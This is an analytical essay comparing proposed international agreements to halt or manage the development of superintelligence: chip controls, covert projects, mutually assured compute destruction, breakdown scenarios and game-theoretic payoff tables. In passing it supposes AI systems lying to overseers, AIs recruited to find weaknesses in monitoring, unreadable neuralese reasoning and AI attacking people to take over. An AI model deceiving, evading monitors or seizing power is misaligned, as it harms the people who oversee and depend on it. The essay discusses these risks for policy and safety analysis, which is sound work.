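The claim is most convincing for new chips. AI chipmakers depend not only on TSMC and ASML but also on very fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If the United States, China and their close allies all refused to supply a country, it could hardly build an up-to-date AI chip by itself. Its existing chips would slowly wear out or become obsolete.

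An agreement's success would depend on China joining. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading more than 2,000 companies that aim to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. MIRI thinks China's progress is slow because the technology is complex. Even so, a coalition without China would face a rival with its own factories, a large stock of chips and some of the best AI researchers in the world.

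Chips already sold are a weaker point. MIRI says it is vital that every country with very large numbers of them joins, which is a demanding condition. A country outside the agreement might also buy more through smugglers. If it obtained a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China, it would have 66,000 H100-equivalents and could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about six months. Smuggling would be harder for it than it was for China, because both superpowers would be trying to stop it and it would probably have less money. But the coalition would have to block smuggling far more effectively than export controls have so far.

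Controls on cloud computing would stop anyone from training a forbidden model on rented chips in a member country, but they would not affect data centres in countries that have not joined.

Ideas and people can also leave the coalition, so MIRI's ban on research would apply to citizens of member states even when they are abroad. Those who broke it could face arrest, and the coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work. MIRI admits that a few experts moving abroad could make a large difference to a small programme, and that outside research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but it expects this to take a country with little compute many years. If the coalition had 1,000 times as many chips and outsiders' methods improved threefold a year, cancelling the advantage would take a little over six years. Outsiders with few chips would probably improve their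 methods more slowly than that. Under Plan A, however, they could read the coalition's research.

A country also has reasons to stay out of an agreement. Its companies could avoid the cost of inspection and profit from selling AI that members were forbidden to build, while everyone shared the danger. To counter this, MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members and giving members access to supervised computing power. The richest members would pay for most of the early monitoring. These measures would probably attract many small countries, but they might not attract a wealthy one that thought it could win the race to superintelligence.

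Yudkowsky and Soares do not think any country that understood the danger would want to win a race to superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they argue that leaders who were certain that superintelligence would kill them too would sign the treaty and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. People who expect defections, they argue, imagine leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death.

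That follows if every leader shares Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, but AI researchers disagree about the risk, so some leaders probably will too. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, and say that the agreement's members should be ready to use force. That threat is believable against a country with a few exposed data centres, but much less so against one with nuclear weapons, whose leaders might think their attackers were bluffing.

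MIRI hopes that at least as many countries would join as have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Even with that many members, the NPT has not kept nuclear weapons from India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which left. The world has survived having a few more nuclear states, but MIRI believes it would not survive even one superintelligence.

So MIRI's claim holds for small countries with few chips, if China is a member and enforcement is much better than it has been. It does not hold for China, and it is doubtful for a rich or nuclear-armed country that already has many chips.

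Alexander thinks other countries matter less. Under Plan A they would get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but he calls this "a nice gesture", because no other country can do much with AI by itself. Rodriguez and Cox report a stricter aim: to include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. That seems wiser, since Plan A would publish its methods, leaving a country's supply of chips as its main limit. A conditional agreement would be the easiest to join, because it asks for little at first. But until the halt began, countries outside it could keep buying chips from its members.

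### Where each agreement is most exposed

A conditional agreement is the most vulnerable to better methods, because it lets developers use them on as many chips as they can buy and relies on people recognising the danger in time to stop. A halt would be much safer for its first few years, but it would become vulnerable to better methods later, because a ban on research would have to keep working long after most of today's researchers had retired.

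Managed scaling is the most exposed to covert projects, at least per year that it lasts. A secret laboratory could use most of the published research, and the longer governments wait before they start, the more chips there are to hide. The main protection is that a hidden project would be short of chips, but the estimate of how much this would slow it is very uncertain. A conditional agreement would be even worse if it delayed counting chips until the halt.

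States outside the agreement are the biggest problem for a halt. A halt offers them less than Plan A does, and they could overtake its members more easily because those members would have stopped scaling AI. If China stayed outside, none of the three types of agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence.

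## What happens if an agreement breaks down

An agreement can also fail openly, when a government withdraws or stops obeying it. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A about an even chance of dissolving or badly weakening by 2040. A failed deal would still have delayed the race by some years, but it would also have changed what countries own and know when the race restarts. Some critics think Plan A would make the restarted race much more dangerous.

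### A hundred times more chips

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to people who stop a fire at the city gates, then build huge structures out of dry tinder, which represents chips, to help them study it. Plan A holds back better methods from about 2030, when an intelligence explosion is close, while companies keep adding chips. If governments then stopped enforcing the limits, automated researchers would have far more chips than they would have had in 2030. Researchers call this held-back capacity a compute overhang.

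Davidson takes his growth rates from one of Plan A's supplements, in which computing power rises about fivefold a year at first and more slowly from 2034. That makes it roughly 100 times the 2030 level by the start of 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. He combines this with an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5²) in 2033 and 625 times faster (5⁴) in 2040. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

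Forbidden methods would also accumulate, and a government that left the agreement could start using all the published ones at once. More companies and countries would have enough chips to set off a fast intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this would make the agreement less stable, because anyone who feared that a rival could reach superintelligence within a week would be tempted to get there first.

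### How far to trust the factor of five

Davidson gives no range for the factor of 5. The AI Futures Project's estimate for covert projects, a factor of 6 with an interval from 3.5 to 8, suggests one. The choice greatly affects the result because the calculation multiplies the factor by itself four times.

| Speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute | Length of a one-year explosion with 100 times the compute | Length with 10,000 times the compute |
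|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The same factor also probably wouldn't apply at every step. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some research takes time however many chips people have. An experiment that needs a week to show a result, for example, can't be finished in a day. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI systems would have to get around almost every such delay at once, with no time to test their workarounds.

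Suppose 5% of the year's work, or 18 days, can't be sped up. If everything else went 25 times faster, the explosion would take 32 days, and no number of chips could bring it below 18. The objection is convincing against the estimate of less than a day, but a month is still far too short for governments to negotiate a new agreement.

Both figures assume that software alone can drive an intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, the resulting feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, but it doesn't claim to show that it would. If a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion in 2030, Plan A's extra chips might make one possible.

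Davidson therefore thinks the harm depends on what would have happened without a deal. If the race was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster intelligence explosion can't make things much worse. If the race would have led to no explosion and carried a 10% risk of extinction, the extra chips could raise that risk a lot.

### A promise to destroy each other's hardware

Davidson had raised this problem when he commented on a draft of Plan A. Zvi writes in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* that the scenario answers it, partly through an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would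 stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

One author explains that the data centres would be on a rival's border because a country can't defend them there, but can wreck the machines as it leaves so that the rival doesn't capture them. If the data centres were at home, the two countries might fight over them, or might decide that destroying them was too great a loss. Each country would also keep in "cold storage" about as many chips as it had before the deal, exempt from the threat of destruction. Destroying the data centres would therefore return everyone to roughly the hardware of 2030. 80,000 Hours lists this reversibility as one of the plan's four principles.

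The idea has a forerunner in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by covertly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme case, by bombing a data centre. The paper called this mutual assured AI malfunction and argued that it already described relations between the leading AI powers. On this view, the threat needs no treaty, because data centres are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. Plan A would instead create the threat by treaty and put the targets within easy reach. After Plan A came out, one co-author complained that it had not credited the paper.

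Iran has already struck data centres that American companies depend on, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. But stopping a superpower's AI programme would take much more than hitting a few buildings. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models how long such strikes would delay superintelligence if the country attacked kept racing to build it. The paper combines a forecast of each country's chips with a model of how compute leads to better methods, then removes different shares of the chips and compares when superintelligence would arrive.

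Destroying even 90% of a country's chips caused little delay, because each year's new production was larger than the last. Attacking the chip factories early worked much better, but it did little once most of the necessary chips were in place. A strike on both in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years, even when the attacker kept bombing new data centres as they opened. The attacked country could also almost cancel the effect of a single strike on both chips and factories by taking 90% of its surviving chips from their owners and giving them to its leading laboratory.

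The model includes only compute as a target, and it assumes data centres are in ordinary locations, where an attacker would have to strike dozens of sites. Plan A would make the strikes far easier, especially for China, whose forces would otherwise struggle to reach data centres in America. But the results suggest that a country that had already broken the deal could recover within a few years of losing its data centres, unless its rival also destroyed the factories.

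### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The threat works only if the other side notices a violation quickly. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks and inspectors need several days to confirm a violation, the violator may already have a large lead. It could also copy its new models and methods elsewhere before losing the data centre. Plan A's slow outside connections would make copying models harder, since sending a large one would take weeks. But a government with staff in the building might carry the disks out, and a description of a better method would be small enough to send quickly.

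Inspection also gets harder as the number of chips grows. To be sure that nobody is misusing a million chips out of 200 million, inspectors have to account for 99.5% of them. If the total grows 100-fold, that rises to 99.995%. Davidson adds that a violator could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, and proposes that developers train AIs everywhere to refuse such work. A reader who replied on Forethought's site thought good enough verification of compute would solve most of the problems Davidson raises. It would solve the inspection problem but do less about the others.

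The second difficulty is destroying the hardware in time. A violator could have secretly disabled the switches on its chips, and could fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres. That might work for two countries, but it gets complicated with three. If Europe caught up and put half its data centres within reach of China and half within reach of the United States, the United States could no longer stop a European project without help from China, which might have joined the project.

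Davidson worries most about whether governments would choose to destroy a violator's data centres. Suppose the United States breaks the deal. If China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy China's, and both economies will lose data centres they could have kept had China joined the race instead. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and companies would lobby far harder to save most of the economy.

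The comparison with nuclear deterrence that the name suggests is poor. Under mutually assured destruction, fear of retaliation keeps each country from firing its missiles, which is the result everyone wants. That fear also discourages each country from destroying the other's data centres, but Plan A needs a country to do so, and to accept the retaliation, when its rival has broken a rule about research. This is closer to promising to launch missiles at a country that has violated an arms treaty.

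The warning is also less clear than in the nuclear case, where radar can show whether missiles are in the air. One critic of Plan A asks how well nuclear deterrence would have worked if the only alarm had been a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, deciding that someone might have launched. Algorism observes that in most of the failure scenarios in the plan's appendix, the monitoring works, but the people in charge explain the alarm away.

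Davidson suggests handing the decision to very reliable AI systems as the number of chips grows, and having them bomb the data centres when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck two economies. Governments would also be trusting AI with this decision during a slowdown they had agreed to because they did not yet trust AI.

Withholding the "continue" messages would be a milder option than bombing. If China stopped sending them for a few days while it investigated, the American chips would stand idle. The United States would presumably respond in kind, so this would still be expensive, but a government might do it on weaker evidence than it would need for bombing, because it could reverse the decision a week later. This option depends on the switches still working, so inspectors would have to test them often.

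### Freezing the hardware instead

Davidson's alternative resembles the Lightcone commenter's. Governments would ban new chip factories and further growth in computing power, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. The stock of hardware to protect or destroy would then stop growing. He also thinks this would keep more options open, because governments could allow more chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, but would find it very hard to get rid of chips they had already allowed.

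He acknowledges that it has serious drawbacks. AI that becomes more capable through extra computing power can keep its reasoning readable, while smaller and more efficient systems may need to reason in neuralese, which people can't read. Better methods also leak to covert projects. He would limit these leaks by tightening security, preferring methods that work only on a very large scale, and designing legitimate hardware and software to work well only with each other.

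The reader on Forethought's site raised two further objections. The first is that software progress is less predictable, since somebody might find a new approach that learns from far less data. The second is that the US and China would have to agree which research was acceptable, which is much harder than counting chips.

The argument about keeping options open also covers only one side of the problem. Governments could destroy chips if they were willing to, but they can't make researchers forget a method. If an agreement based on better methods failed after ten years, researchers would still know those methods, and could use them to get much more out of 2030 chips than was possible in 2030. It's hard to say how fast an intelligence explosion would then be, and Davidson's calculation doesn't cover this case. He is unsure which route is safer and only leans towards starting with software.

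### Safety knowledge against speed

The reviewer who largely endorses Plan A thinks the danger of an intelligence explosion depends less on its speed than on how much people know about alignment when it starts. A breakdown in 2037 would lead to a faster explosion than one in 2030, but if people learn something about alignment every year, the explosion would start with better safety methods. He also doubts that it would go as fast as it could, because both people and AI systems would have some control over the pace.

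This is a good reply for a company or government that wants to be careful, but it is weaker in a panic, because a safety method that takes a month to apply is no use to someone who thinks a rival will finish in two weeks. Davidson argues that Plan A would make such fears reasonable.

Another Plan A author roughly estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, and a 20% chance if nobody slows down. If the deal had an even chance of holding and every breakdown ended in disaster, the overall chance of a great future would still be about 48%, so on his numbers the deal is clearly worth trying.

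Someone who thinks the future would go well 90% of the time without a deal should reach the opposite conclusion, because breakdowns would have to go well at least 85% of the time for the deal to improve the odds. Most of the disagreement about dry tinder therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the present race is.

The same author concedes that a slowdown can do net harm. Governments might start too early, use up the public's patience, lose their lead over less careful rivals and leave more chips in the world than before. He thinks even a crude slowdown is probably better than none, but estimates only a 50% chance of a great future with one.

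### When a halt ends

A halt would have to last longer than Plan A. If it faced the same risk of collapse each year as Plan A, an even chance of lasting ten years would mean a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty. The yearly risk might fall as governments got used to the arrangement, or it might rise because the halt would have to outlast at least seven American presidential elections and the retirement of most of the leaders who signed it. According to Zvi, Plan A holds that the collapse of a halt could be quite bad.

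The severity of a breakdown would depend on how many chips existed by then. Under MIRI's draft, data centres would still be running existing models, so their machines would be ready for use in training when the agreement ended. A company with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about four months. If the Executive Council had used its power to cap chip production, the race would restart roughly where it had stopped, at about the same speed. If it had let factories keep making chips for customers, a thirty-year halt could build up a larger overhang than Plan A would.

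Methods would probably also improve a little, however strict the ban on research. At 5% a year, they would be about four times better after thirty years, which is small compared with Plan A's 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Safety research done during a halt might not help much with the AI systems built after it, though. Plan A says that lessons from one generation of AI may carry over poorly to the next. One Plan A author imagines a long pause before the invention of the transformer, when people would have studied systems that nobody later used. MIRI hopes for a more general theory, which would stay useful for longer if researchers could find it. If a halt failed after twenty years without such a theory, people would have gained twenty years without superintelligence, but not a much better chance of surviving it.

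One reader of Plan A wanted to make a quick restart impossible by having the countries destroy many of their AI chips, along with the leading chip factories and the machines that supply them, and break up the teams that knew how to build them. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* gives this some support, estimating that losing the few most advanced chipmaking and packaging factories would remove over 90% of new computing power for years. One of Plan A's authors replied that the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, though, like Plan S, it is vulnerable to hidden chips.

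One advantage of the proposal over mutually assured compute destruction is that governments would destroy the hardware when they signed, while they were still frightened of AI and willing to cooperate. Under Plan A, they would have to destroy it after cooperation had failed.

### Which country a breakdown would favour

A breakdown would also change the balance between the United States and China. In Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. The reserves in cold storage follow the older balance, with 80% for the United States and 8% for China. China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States if the deal ended and nobody destroyed anything, but a tenth as much if both sides carried out the threat.

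Davidson takes this as another reason to doubt that China would act, since it would give up most of its relative strength. Under the same figures, the United States would have the opposite incentive, because a president who thought the deal was about to collapse anyway could restore a tenfold lead by triggering the destruction, though with enormous damage to the economy. The critic who asked about the panel of experts sees a danger from the Chinese side too. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might want to destroy both countries' hardware for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

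China would keep the published research and probably the latest chip technology whatever happened to the hardware, and it already has the stronger manufacturing industry. Davidson thinks China could plausibly end up ahead, and fears that this would lead to a single global dictator. He still considers the objection far from decisive, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. Chinese officials could reasonably fear the same outcome from a ten-to-one American lead.

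A halt would disturb the balance between the United States and China less if it also capped chip production. The United States would keep its advantage in chips, and no company would have to publish its methods. The US lead of about six months over the nearest Chinese company would probably matter little after a few decades, when the people who built the leading models had moved on to other work.

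### What each agreement leaves behind

| Agreement that fails | Chips | Methods | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt with production capped | About as many as at the start | Slightly better | Mostly theory and work on smaller models |
| Halt with production uncapped | Many more | Slightly better | The same |
| Plan A, hardware intact | Up to 10,000 times as many | Better, public, with forbidden ones ready to use | The most, if the plan has gone well |
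| Plan A, hardware destroyed | Roughly the level before the deal | The same | The same |
| Frozen hardware, advancing software | About as many as at the start | Much better | Substantial, but on systems that may be harder to understand |
| Conditional halt | As many as companies could buy | Whatever brought AI to the danger sign | Whatever companies did during the race |

If a conditional halt failed soon after it began, governments would be in a poor position, because developers would be one step from dangerous AI and would still have their newest models, best methods and all their chips. If factories kept making chips during the halt at the rate of Plan A's early years, there would be 25 times as many chips after two years, and on Davidson's assumptions an intelligence explosion would be nearly 10 times faster. Members would therefore need to stop chip production on the same day as training.

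The halt with capped production is the least likely to leave people in more danger than having no agreement. Plan A could turn out better than the halt or much worse, depending heavily on when it broke down. In 2031 there would not yet be many extra chips. By 2038, in the story, engineers can set an AI's goals directly, and even a very fast intelligence explosion might go well. The worst time would be in between, when countries had enough chips for an explosion lasting weeks but still could not tell whether their AI systems were lying to them.

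## Whether governments could agree, and to which kind of deal

All of these agreements need the United States and China to sign and then comply. Many people who take superintelligence seriously think that will never happen.

### The case against any treaty

Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that a ban must hold everywhere, because if data centres were legal only in Iceland, developers could build superintelligence there. States would therefore have to back the law with force and say plainly that they fear superintelligence more than they dislike using their armies. He would apply this even to North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built a secret data centre and ignored every warning, the other powers would destroy it with conventional weapons. He expects they would rarely have to, because people avoid force they can see coming.

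A critic who replied to Yudkowsky on the discussion site LessWrong thinks no law could stop powerful states from building superintelligence, because they obey international law only when forced to, and a nuclear power is hard to force. In 1994 Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads in return for written guarantees from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it anyway. The critic adds that today's leaders tend to make enormous threats, retreat, and call the result a success, so Yudkowsky's plain warnings would not deter a government that expected another retreat.

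*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* compares the book's call for a treaty to asking a homeowners' association for a stern resolution when drug cartels are about to fight in the street. The reviewer, who has a background in social science and national security, has no better plan to recommend, but says that one equal to the threat might need a world government that banned AI. Alternatively, it might mean forcing everyone who knows how to build AI into a kind of monastery without technology, and hunting down anyone who refused. Either way, people would have to accept a nuclear war with China if it came to that. The reviewer doubts that these plans would work, but thinks that they at least could. The reviewer also suspects that any successful shutdown would have to make AI unprofitable, since otherwise somebody would build it for the money. Still, the reviewer would press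 a pause button at once if one existed and had no side effects.

Leaders might also want to risk building superintelligence because they think they could gain from it, whereas both sides expected to lose a nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that governments which understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling months behind could leave them behind forever. There is also a financial incentive to keep developing AI, which earns a great deal of money, while nuclear weapons are very expensive to maintain.

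Leaders' personal motives could also make agreement harder. One commenter on LessWrong writes that most leaders are over 50 and may see medicine developed by a superintelligence as their only chance of not dying of old age. He thinks they might privately accept a 20% risk of extinction for that chance. Others replied that ordinary people are horrified by a 5% risk of destroying the world, and that many leaders would dismiss radical life extension as science fiction. But a leader who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone would probably also believe that it could cure ageing.

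Finally, a government may not trust its rival's promise. Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible, argues that a country can keep nuclear weapons unused as a deterrent, but building superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that kept its promise would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. The Soviet Union cheated on a similar scale when it employed tens of thousands of people in a banned biological weapons programme, which Western intelligence missed for most of its existence. Yudkowsky's critic concludes that a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because the most careful company would stop while authoritarian governments carried on in secret.

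The argument about law is the weakest of these, because laws against burglary do some good even though police don't catch every burglar. Someone replying to the critic noted that North Korea badly wanted a nuclear bomb but took 21 years to test one after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is twice the delay Plan A asks for. The same person argued that other countries would probably have intervened much more in Ukraine if they had seen the war as a threat to humanity's existence.

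The argument about gambling is harder to answer, because no inspection clause changes what leaders want.

### Three ways to see the race

Whether a leader would gamble on building superintelligence depends on how likely disaster seems, how bad it would be, and how much the winner would gain. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, combines these in a simple model where two countries each choose to pause or build. If both pause, nothing changes. If either builds, there is some chance of disaster for both. If disaster is avoided, one country wins and the other loses, and if both build, each is equally likely to win.

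The tables below put illustrative numbers into that model. A pause by both sides scores 0, winning scores 10, and doom scores −90. Losing scores −10 in the first two tables. Each table shows one country's average scores, and the rival's table would look the same.

In a **stag hunt**, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, so each should hunt the stag only if the other will. The race to superintelligence resembles a stag hunt if building it carries a 20% chance of doom.

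| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0 | −26 |
| Country builds | −10 | −18 |

Each country does better to pause if its rival pauses and to build if its rival builds. Both would rather pause together, but an agreement needs assurance, meaning good reason for each side to believe that the other will comply. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member, similarly describes Plan A as a way for both countries to take their time without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

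With a 5% chance of doom, the race looks like a **prisoner's dilemma**. Each side does better by building, whether or not the other side builds, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race.

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0 | −14 |
| Country builds | 5 | −4.5 |

Here an agreement needs verification and penalties larger than the 5 points a government hopes to gain by cheating. The AI Futures Project argues that under Plan A, a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of victory and so would not be worth starting. A commenter replied that China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. That gives China a reason to sign, but it would get the same slowdown if it complied. Cheating would add only the small chance of victory, and it would put the deal at risk.

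In a **deadlock**, both sides prefer the race to a joint pause. This could happen if leaders put the chance of doom at 1% and thought that losing the race would leave them only 2 points worse off.

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0 | −2.9 |
| Country builds | 9 | 3.1 |

Inspectors can't help here because neither government wants the deal. An agreement becomes possible only if leaders change their beliefs about the danger or their governments are offered more for cooperating.

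In this model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds W ÷ (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom. That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, but the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. A leader who would accept up to a 20% risk of extinction for a chance at immortality rates doom as only four times as bad as winning is good, and would see a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 20%.

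The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, so the philosopher correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear still makes a deal harder. In the first table, pausing is the better choice if the rival is at least 44% likely to comply. If losing scored −50 instead of −10, the rival would have to be at least 71% likely to comply. Aschenbrenner's worry about being left behind still matters, even if both countries are frightened enough to prefer a pause.

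The philosopher also relies mostly on what company executives say about the risk, including Amodei's and Elon Musk's estimates of 10% or more, though governments would be the ones signing the treaty. A commenter who sorted the players using the same three games guessed that the American government saw a deadlock and the companies saw a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, but admitted to having no idea about China. Another thought the real obstacle was a handful of Americans who wanted to extend an already large lead. If those guesses are right, better inspection equipment alone won't persuade the American government to negotiate.

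The Institute for Law & AI describes one way to change the interests of the United States and China. They would fund a joint laboratory, each get its own version of the resulting model, and divide the computing power for running it roughly equally. Each would then have less to fear from the other's success. But the laboratory could still build superintelligence, so the two countries would also need to limit its work.

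Yudkowsky had already described the race as something like a stag hunt in his 2023 article for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, writing that "we all live or die as one". His critic on LessWrong largely agrees that both sides would lose, but thinks leaders act on the payoffs they perceive, and that those who doubt the danger will keep seeing the race as worth winning. The two disagree mainly about whether leaders will recognise the danger in time, and the critic expects convincing evidence to arrive too late to use. The semi-outsider reviewer thinks AI might attack before it was strong enough to be sure of winning, and that the survivors might then be willing to stop.

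### Which deal would be easier to sell

Managed scaling would appeal to governments because their countries would keep getting richer from AI. In the deadlock table, each country gets 3.1 from a race and nothing from a pause. If supervised growth were worth 4 to each, both would prefer the deal to the race, and the deadlock would become a prisoner's dilemma. Each could still get 9 by cheating, so they would need strong verification. Plan A's limits on capability are also harder to verify than a complete stop.

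Voters might not like the benefits, either. 80,000 Hours reports that in the Plan A story, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. One of the plan's authors thinks a halt is probably a bit harder to achieve politically than Plan A, but says this isn't obvious, since people who generally dislike technology would prefer a halt to a plan that automates much of the economy.

Supporters of a halt can offer benefits too. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) proposes that America ban superintelligence but keep specialised tools, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Americans would get new medicines without autonomous agents taking their jobs. This could be easier to defend to American voters than a plan for 80 million robots. It is a weaker offer to finance ministers, because it gives up most of the growth that Plan A promises.

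How much the benefits matter to a leader depends on how frightened that leader is. Suppose a leader thinks an uncontrolled race has a 20% chance of ending in doom, and that supervision would reduce this to 5%. On the scale used above, the remaining risk subtracts 4.5 points, nearly half the value of winning the race. That leader should prefer a halt unless supervised growth is worth more than 4.5 points. For a leader who puts the original risk at 1%, the remaining risk would barely matter. So governments that are only mildly worried are the easiest to persuade to accept managed scaling, but they also have the least reason to accept foreign inspectors in their data centres.

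A supporter of a halt argued on LessWrong that people exaggerate the political difference between halting AI scaling and managing it. Both plans begin by moving nearly all AI chips to places where rival governments can inspect them, which is a huge demand. Governments that had agreed to it would already be taking the danger very seriously, so the few further steps to a halt might be fairly easy. A reader of Plan A similarly argued that a world willing to adopt the plan might also be willing to dismantle the chip industry. One person objected that managed scaling could begin with monitoring how chips are used, without moving them. That would be easier for governments to accept, but it would be a weaker deal than Plan A.

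The same supporter thinks a halt has simpler rules. "Everyone stops" is easy to understand and build support for. Under managed scaling, regulators have to decide which training runs are safe, and do it well for years while companies lobby them. A halt would also remove the commercial pressure to release the next model, which might help researchers think more clearly about whether their safety methods work.

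A critic of Plan A points out that it explains at length how governments would inspect and destroy each other's chips, but says very little about how they would settle a disagreement over what to allow. In the plan's scenario, countries weight votes by bargaining power, which the critic thinks amounts to two presidents shouting at each other. States usually sign agreements partly to get something better than that, such as the World Trade Organization's procedure for disputes. China's leader would have to accept a definite danger, that Washington could wreck China's economy, in order to reduce a vague one. The critic suspects that nobody has filled the gap because neither superpower would accept a procedure that suited the other. One of the plan's authors replied that even without such a procedure the plan would be much better than the present race, and that they would welcome a better design.

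Under MIRI's draft, the halt stays in place if governments disagree, whereas managed scaling requires the two governments to reach a new agreement every time the ceiling rises. But a halt is simpler only for hardware. The halt's supporter on LessWrong concedes that a ban on research would lead to many arguments about what counts as safety work.

The halt's main political weakness is that it would have to last much longer than Plan A. One Plan A author says the group has run several war games of this sort of agreement, and that the agreement often breaks down. He thinks this matters much more than whether a halt is harder to sign.

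China might not want either deal. The critic of Plan A notes that China leads the United States in making batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity, and estimates that it is only about eight months behind in AI. A confident, rising power may not believe that such a small gap could ruin it. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the country that is falling behind usually does. The best time to negotiate may therefore be when both governments think they could lose.

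### Whether a weak pause would make things worse

Some people who would like a strong pause oppose a weak one. One of them fears a world where AI development is officially illegal while the American and Chinese governments run well-funded secret programmes. In that world, safety researchers would lose access to the best models, and the public would no longer see how capable AI had become, so fewer people would support a strong pause.

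The objector is comparing when dangerous AI would arrive with when adequate safety methods would be ready. Suppose at today's pace dangerous AI is 5 years away and adequate safety methods are 10 years away. A pause would let safety researchers finish first only if it slowed AI development more than twice as much as it slowed their work.

| | Speed of AI progress | Speed of safety research | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety methods arrive |
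|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Normal | Normal | 5 years | 10 years |
| Weak pause | Half | A fifth | 10 years | 50 years |
| Strong pause | A twentieth | A fifth | 100 years | 50 years |

The weak pause gains five years but leaves the safety researchers much further behind. The strong pause sets them back just as much but still lets them finish first. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone could support a strong pause and reject a weak one. If safety researchers could keep working at nearly full speed during a weak pause, it would do little harm, so the objection depends on how much the pause slows them.

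People who replied to Yudkowsky's critic were more optimistic about a flawed treaty. One thought it would delay superintelligence by at least ten years, because another country would have to hire the scientists, buy the chips and run a programme for a decade while everyone else ignored it. That is plausible for a newcomer such as India or the United Arab Emirates, but less so for the two governments the critic is worried about, which already have the chips and the scientists.

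The objector also worries that a weak pause would use up political will. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* sorts past moratoriums on technology into those that were soon lifted, such as the 1974 pause on some genetic engineering research, and those that governments later turned into indefinite bans. Neither pattern fits the worry very well. A pause that is soon lifted might waste an opportunity, but one that becomes a ban gives the objector what the objector wanted. The post warns against that second outcome and argues that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. Few companies were making much money from genetic engineering in 1974, though, so that pause is weak evidence about how a pause on AI would go.

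Others think partial deals make stricter ones possible. The halt supporter on LessWrong would take whatever national and international cooperation is available, start with the easy parts and build momentum. A commenter on the semi-outsider review thought any AI treaty would make stronger measures seem more normal.

A deal to register chips and test inspection equipment would suit both sides, because even those who fear a weak pause want governments to start building systems to control and monitor chips. It would announce no pause, so nobody would have a reason to hide their work, and inspectors would learn things they'd need later. The objection to a weak pause is right about a deal that declares a halt before anyone can check it, because governments would take on most of the political burden of a halt and get little of the safety.

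### What people mean by "infeasible"

When people call an agreement infeasible, they may mean that governments don't want it today, that governments won't want it later, or that it would fail even if they did. People often argue for one of these claims as if it proved another.

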